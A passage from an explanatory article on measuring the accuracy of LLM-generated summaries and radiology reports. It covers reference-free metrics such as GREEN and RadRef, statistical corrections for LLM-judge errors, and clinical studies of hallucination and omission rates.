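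There is also some evidence that the bias does little harm in practice. In 2021, Agrawal and colleagues found that one of the translation metrics did not overrate systems whose output resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if that study did not find it distorting the rankings. *Lexara-RF* (2026) compared reference-free and reference-based scores for AI agents that answer questions about data with text and charts. On 11 of 13 aspects of quality, the two kinds of score did not differ significantly in how well they agreed with people. This does not prove that there is no difference, and the test did not cover what happens once developers optimise for the score.

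Deutsch and colleagues accept that some qualities, including faithfulness to the source, have to be judged without a reference. They recommend using such scores to diagnose a system's behaviour, not as a target to maximise. This is sensible advice for source precision, which any system can maximise by copying one sentence from the source. It is a much weaker objection to checking specific facts, such as whether the council voted seven to two.

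### GREEN and the findings a radiologist left out

Radiology provides a practical test of both approaches. A model's report on an X-ray is usually scored against a radiologist's report on the same image, but radiologists differ in how much they write down. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) collected 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. One from Saudi Arabia mentions a single abnormality and describes the rest of the image as unremarkable, while one from the United States covers the tubes, heart, lungs, pleura and bones in turn. If the Saudi report were the reference, a generated report as detailed as the American one would contain many unmatched findings.

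GREEN, from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, is a widely tested metric that compares the two reports without looking at the image. A language model counts the matched findings and six types of error, and the score is

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

GREEN counts six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not mention, and a missing comparison. Because the judge is given only the reports, it cannot distinguish a false finding from a real one that the radiologist left out. In a sample of GREEN's output, one typical "error" is that the generated report mentions a discussion between doctors and the reference does not.

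The instructions to the judge are also inconsistent. They list false and missing findings as errors, then limit the evaluation to findings that appear in both reports. Suppose the facts in the worked example were all clinically significant findings. A judge that follows the list of errors scores A and C at 6 ÷ (6 + 6 + 2), or 0.43, and B at 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.75. A judge that follows the later instruction scores all three at 1.00, so A and C tie in both cases.

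GREEN agrees with radiologists better than older metrics do. On ReXVal, a set of 200 generated reports for 50 X-rays, its rank correlation with the number of errors counted by six radiologists was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for ROUGE and 0.35 for BLEU. But the radiologists used the same six error types as GREEN, and some of those types are defined by comparison with the reference, so the correlation does not show whether findings absent from the reference were wrong. In a separate test, two radiologists saw the X-ray and chose between two generated reports. When they agreed, GREEN matched their choice 62% of the time. The confidence interval was 49% to 75%, so the result could be due to chance.

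In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) found that GREEN was the most robust of four existing metrics across different scans and parts of the body. They also found that metrics like these tend to miscount errors such as omissions, even when their overall scores follow expert opinion.

### Checking the report against the image

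RadRef, from Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, does without the radiologist's report. Unlike FActScore, it can detect omissions, because it builds its own list of what the image shows. It works in three steps:

1. An image model, MedGemma-27B, estimates the probability of each of 69 possible findings. For each one it answers two opposite questions, whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. A model that answers yes to both ends up at 0.5, meaning that it does not know. A second model writes five descriptions of the image, and the probability cannot be lower than the share of these that mention the finding.
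2. A language model sorts the findings into those the report asserts, those it denies and those it does not mention.
3. If I is the probability of a finding, asserting it earns I − 0.75, denying it earns 0.25 − I, and not mentioning it earns 0.

The metric gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the patient's symptoms and to those the image model predicts with high confidence. It then divides the report's total by the highest possible total for that image, so omitting a finding lowers the score by the credit that a correct statement would have added.

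In one case, the image model assigned a probability of 0.80 to fluid around the lung and 0.36 to widening of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The radiologist mentioned the fluid, which adds 0.05 to the score before weighting. The generated report omitted the fluid, which adds nothing, and listed the widening as present, which subtracts 0.39. Across all findings, the radiologist's report scored 0.20 and the generated one 0.04.

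Schwartz and colleagues compared RadRef on ReXVal with GREEN and two other metrics that use a reference, CRIMSON and RadFact. The table shows how often each metric put two reports on the same X-ray in the same order as the radiologists' error counts:

| | False findings | Omissions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| RadRef | 69.8% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
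| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |

RadRef almost matches GREEN without using the reference. The figures exclude pairs that a metric scored equally, and RadRef gave different scores to only 62% of pairs. Counting each tie as half right reduces its combined result to 64.3%. The reports in ReXVal are also real reports on other patients, not model output.

For a more realistic test, two radiologists checked 200 reports on 100 further X-rays directly against the images. Half the reports came from two report-writing models and half from the original radiologists. In comparisons of the two reports on each image, RadRef's rank correlation with the two readers' omission counts was 0.30, and the readers' correlation with each other was 0.39. GREEN was excluded from this comparison because it uses the original radiologist's report as its reference. In rankings of the generated reports across different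 images, RadRef agreed with one reader on 64% of pairs and with the other on 53%, barely better than chance. Because the readers disagreed so much, the study cannot establish how accurate the metric is.

The main danger is that RadRef treats the image model's mistakes as the truth. MedGemma-27B had a confident false-negative rate of 17.5%, where a confident false negative is a finding that radiologists reported but the model considered probably absent. A radiologist who correctly reports such a finding loses points for it. In a set of 500 X-rays, 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports scored below zero, the score of a report that states no findings. Nobody has checked case by case whether the radiologist or the image model was right. On average, the radiologists' reports scored higher than the generated ones, so the metric is safer for comparing systems over many images than for judging one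 report.

The result also depends heavily on the image model. With MedGemma-4B, a smaller relative, agreement on ReXVal fell to 43.3%, so the metric tended to rank reports in the wrong order. If a report generator shared its image model with the metric, both could miss the same fracture and the report would lose no points, which is the problem that Deutsch and colleagues describe. Schwartz and colleagues advise testing any new image model on reports that radiologists have already ranked, so a metric that needs no reference still needs human judgements to validate it.

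## Auditing the judge and reporting the scores

When a score relies on an LLM judge, people need to check some of the judge's decisions. For reference precision, checking a few dozen unmatched facts per system is often enough to show whether a low score is due to false statements or a short reference.

### Checking a sample of unmatched facts

To estimate a system's source precision, the evaluator can take these steps:

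1. List the unmatched facts in all the system's summaries and draw a random sample.
2. Give two people each fact, the sentence it came from and the full source, but not the name of the system.
3. Have them sort the facts independently, under a written rule about inferences, and settle their disagreements.
4. Calculate *a*, the share of the sampled facts that the source supports.

Suppose that half of a system's facts match the reference, and that the source supports 40 of 60 sampled unmatched facts. Then *a* is 0.67, with a standard error of

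√(a(1 − a) ÷ 60) = 0.061

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 0.55 to 0.79. With reference precision fixed at 0.50, source precision is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.67, or 0.83. Its interval is about 0.77 to 0.89. Four times as many facts would halve the width of that interval, making it 0.80 to 0.86.

This calculation assumes that the source supports every matched fact. A second sample can be used to test that assumption. If people check 60 matched facts and find 54 in the source, source precision falls to 0.78, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.85.

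### Why facts from one summary are not independent

The formula for the standard error treats the 60 facts as 60 separate pieces of evidence. But a system that confuses two speakers in a meeting may get five facts wrong because of one mistake. If the sample contains all five, those errors provide less information than five errors from different meetings would.

Suppose the 60 facts come from ten documents, six from each. In six documents the source supports every sampled fact, in one it supports four, and in three it supports none. The total is still 40, but the result now depends heavily on how many documents with unsupported facts happened to be in the test set. The spread between documents gives an interval for source precision of about 0.69 to 0.97, more than twice as wide as before.

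The usual remedy is a *cluster bootstrap*. A program draws ten documents at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and keeps all the sampled facts from each. It recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. It should also recalculate reference precision each time, because that varies between documents too. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a function for this kind of resampling. Another option is the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) borrows from the social sciences. It counts each cluster as a single observation if the scores within it are perfectly correlated, and makes no adjustment if they are uncorrelated.

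How much this matters depends on the data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals in 1,200 pairs from 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups instead of pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but didn't change the most common ranking of the models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) used 406 test items from only 34 documents. Some items were about contradictions between two documents, so the bootstrap kept linked documents together. For clinical notes, an evaluator might need to resample patients instead of visits.

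The evaluator can get more information from the same 60 judgements by spreading them over more documents. When comparing two systems, the evaluator should resample both systems' summaries of a document together, because a difficult document affects both.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

With thousands of unmatched facts, an evaluator can have an LLM judge sort them all and ask people to check only some of its decisions. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of supported facts that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of unsupported facts that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

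corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge accepts 0.67 of the unmatched facts, and it judges 90% of supported and 85% of unsupported facts correctly, the corrected share is

(0.67 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.69

Out of 1,000 unmatched facts, about 689 are then supported and 311 are not. The judge accepts 620 of the supported facts and wrongly accepts 47 of the unsupported ones, for a total of 667. Its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, so correcting for them raises source precision only from 0.83 to 0.84.

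For other systems, the judge's errors don't cancel. With the same judge, an observed share of 0.30 becomes 0.20 after correction, and 0.90 becomes 1.00. An imperfect judge therefore overrates poor systems and underrates good ones, making the difference between them look smaller than it is.

The error rates are estimates too, so they add uncertainty of their own. If n is the number of facts the judge sorts, and people have checked m₁ supported and m₀ unsupported facts, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

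[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − a)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + a² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed share, a the corrected share, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The paper's confidence interval also includes adjustments for small samples. If people check 100 facts of each kind and the judge sorts a very large number, the corrected share of 0.69 has an interval of about 0.63 to 0.75. If the judge sorts only 60 facts, the interval widens to about 0.52 to 0.86, which is wider than if people sorted those 60 themselves. A judge therefore saves work only when there are many facts to sort.

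The people who check the judge must follow the same rule about inferences that its prompt gives. Otherwise, if one standard is literal and the other allows inferences, the resulting disagreements will look like judge errors.

### When the correction makes things worse

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. In the example, J is 0.75. If it were 0.10, an error of 0.02 in the observed share would become an error of 0.20 in the corrected share.

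The correction can also fail if the judge is better at checking one system than another. Suppose summary C is typical of its system, so none of the system's unmatched facts have support. Suppose also that these facts are plausible enough that the judge rejects only 60% of them. The observed share is then 0.40. Using the specificity of 0.85 measured on a different system, the evaluator would correct this to 0.33 and report a source precision of 0.67. The true value is 0.50, which the formula gives if the evaluator uses this system's specificity of 0.60.

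Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 0.05 more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 0.13 lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 0.33, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

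The method that did best in Fiedler's tests, PPI++, starts from human labels for each system's own output:

corrected share = human share in the checked sample + λ × (judge's share overall − judge's share in the checked sample)

A program chooses λ to reduce the variance. Suppose λ is 1, people accept 0.67 of the facts in a sample, and the judge accepts 0.70 of that sample but 0.66 of all the facts. The corrected share is then 0.63. A poor judge distorts the result less here, because λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate moves towards the human result. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 0.15, and its interval missed the true difference by starting just above it. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when J is low, instead of looking for a better formula.

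A judge's error rate can change from one dataset to another, so it has to be measured on one's own data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested programs that mark the unsupported words in a text. One based on Llama 2 had an F1 of 0.84 on summaries from the dataset it was trained on, but 0.47 across all the summaries in the benchmark. GPT-5-mini with a simple prompt was more consistent, though its overall F1 was only 0.50. Some of the disagreement between the programs and the human labels arose because annotators often differ on where an unsupported passage begins and ends.

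### Looking for errors among accepted facts

Checking only the claims that a judge rejects misses the errors it accepts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examined both accepted and rejected claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European guidelines.

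The researchers audited all 606 claims that the checker had flagged in its first pass. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines, while 235 were checker errors, 50 were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. An evaluator who counted every flagged claim as a hallucination would have reported about twice as many as the audit confirmed.

For the accepted claims, GPT-5.4 gave a second opinion on a sample of 300 and disputed 11. One practising internist then reviewed 100 of the 300 without seeing either model's verdict. These were all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the others. Three of the disputed claims were wrong, and two of the others. Because the review included every disputed claim but fewer than a third of the rest, the researchers weighted the two groups by their share of the 300:

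miss rate = (289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. Dividing five errors by 100 claims would have given 5%, which is about 1.6 times the estimated rate, not roughly three times as the paper says. Two of the five errors were the same wrong heart-rate threshold in different answers, so the interval may be too narrow if it treats the claims as independent.

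Even a judge with a low miss rate can miss many errors if it accepts most claims. A rate of 3.2% across all 14,274 accepted claims would mean about 450 errors (interval 95 to 963), more than the 284 found among the flagged claims. The checker was also inconsistent. The 284 flagged hallucinations amounted to 59 distinct ones, of which a single run caught only 36% to 41% and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Running a judge only once can therefore misrepresent the system under test.

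An evaluator who samples both the facts the judge accepts and those it rejects can estimate the share of supported facts without using sensitivity and specificity. In the earlier example, the judge accepts 667 of 1,000 facts, of which 93% are supported, and rejects 333, of which 21% are supported. Together, the two groups contain about 690 supported facts, which gives the same share of 0.69.

### How the size of a fact changes the score

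A score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides a text into facts. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 when it counts as a single fact, but 2 out of 3 when the population, the year and the exclusion count as separate facts.

Smaller facts aren't always better, because they can lose their context. A judge might reject "France has a population of 64.5 million" if the evidence gives a figure that includes the overseas departments. *TriQua* therefore keeps the main statement and its qualifiers together for checking but scores them separately.

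Splitting a sentence into claims can also create repeats. From a sentence saying that Ronaldo won two trophies with Corinthians, a program may extract "played for Corinthians" twice, once for each trophy. If both trophy claims were correct but he had never played for the club, the score would be 0.50 with the repeat and 0.67 without it.

With Qwen3.5-397B, the study's main judge, three ways of splitting 157 ChatGPT biographies produced scores that correlated almost equally well with human scores, at 0.88 to 0.89. The choice of method may therefore matter little for comparing texts if the evaluator splits them all the same way. Uneven splitting is more harmful. If a program cuts each of summary A's six matched facts in two but leaves the other six whole, reference precision rises from 0.50 to 0.67 without any change to the summary.

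Models also differ in how many facts they find. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had six older models extract claims from the same Arabic articles. Gemma-27b found an average of 14 per article and GPT-4o found 22. Each model then judged what share of the claims on its own list appeared in various summaries. The average share ranged from 0.14 with GPT-4o to 0.80 with ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic.

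The paper warns that the number of claims affects these scores, but claim counts can't explain most of the gap. Llama-70B extracted almost exactly as many claims as ALLaM, about 16, yet its average score was 0.23. ALLaM was probably much more lenient in deciding that a summary contained a claim. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when both are called "completeness". The judges agreed more on rankings than on scores. Five of the six put ALLaM's summaries first, and all six put Jais-70B's last.

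### Hallucinations and omissions in two clinical studies

Two clinical studies from 2025 report hallucinations and omissions separately instead of combining them into one score. In both, doctors compared the generated text with its source, and neither study used a reference summary.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments, most of which compared prompts for GPT-4. Each experiment used the same 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, giving 450 notes in total. Two of the 50 participating doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

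| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Share that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The hallucination rate is a share of what the model wrote, while the omission rate is a share of what people said in the consultation, including sentences that no doctor would want in a note. Recall over relevant facts could therefore be much lower than 96.5%. The paper stresses that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was, but omissions were so much more common that notes had about three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

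The averages also don't describe any one system. An experiment that first split the transcript into separate facts produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while another prompt produced nine. One of the 18 experiments started from a note that already contained errors, and clinicians wrote the notes in another.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, randomly sampled 100 of about 202,000 visits to a San Francisco hospital. Two resident doctors compared each summary with the original note, which averaged about 800 words. They recorded an *inaccuracy* if the summary contradicted the note, and a *hallucination* if it added something whose correct value the note did not give.

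| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Summaries with an omission | 47% | 50% |
| Summaries with no errors | 33% | 10% |
| Median length in words | 235 | 370 |

GPT-4's 42% is much higher than the 1.47% in the other study mostly because it is the share of summaries, rather than sentences, that contain a hallucination. The notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. Asgari and colleagues also count contradictions as hallucinations, while Williams and colleagues count them separately. With both kinds of error included, GPT-4 made about 0.6 errors per summary in the Williams study, compared with 0.4 hallucinated sentences per note in the Asgari study.

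The test material explains some of the remaining errors. Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-4, 15 filled gaps left by the removal of identifying details. Complete notes would not have these gaps. In one case, GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

Both studies used June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo version was equally old, so the rates don't apply to current models. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Similar differences in units may contribute to that range. Only two of the 30 studies tested their systems on data from another institution or population, and only one analysed risks to patients.

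### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. A report should give:

- who wrote the references, with what instructions and from what material, and how many there are per source
- the average length of the references and of each system's summaries, in words and in facts
- whether unmatched facts counted as errors, dropped out of the score or went to a check against the source, and whether fair inferences passed
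- the share of facts that the source does not support and the share of required facts that are missing, each with its denominator
- which model split the text and which judged it, with the prompts and the number of runs
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, how many facts people checked, and whether the scores are raw or corrected
- confidence intervals, with the unit of resampling and the sources of uncertainty they cover.

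For the system in the sampling example, such a report might read: "One person per document wrote a reference of about 600 characters, and the system's summaries average 900. Reference precision is 0.50, but unmatched facts do not count as errors. Source precision is 0.84 after correction for judge error (0.81 to 0.88, a range that covers only uncertainty in the judge's error rates). Reference recall is 0.75." A reader can then tell that reference precision is low mostly because the references are incomplete.

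The choice of main score depends on what the evaluator needs to find out:

| Purpose | Suitable scores |
|---|---|
| Matching a particular writer's choice of content | Reference precision and recall |
| Deciding whether readers can trust the summary as a record | Source precision, with serious errors counted separately |
| Checking that nothing essential is missing | Recall over vital facts, at a stated length |
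| Choosing between systems that select different details | Source precision and recall against a pooled list |
| Finding out what to fix | Counts of contradicted, unverifiable, missing and unwanted facts |

A score that works for one kind of text may fail on another. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which automatic measures of faithfulness correlated with human judgements at 0.45 to 0.59 on news but at −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts. They also point out that most test collections don't account for what people do with a summary. If doctors will edit and sign a generated note, for example, the evaluator can measure how much work they must do to make it acceptable.
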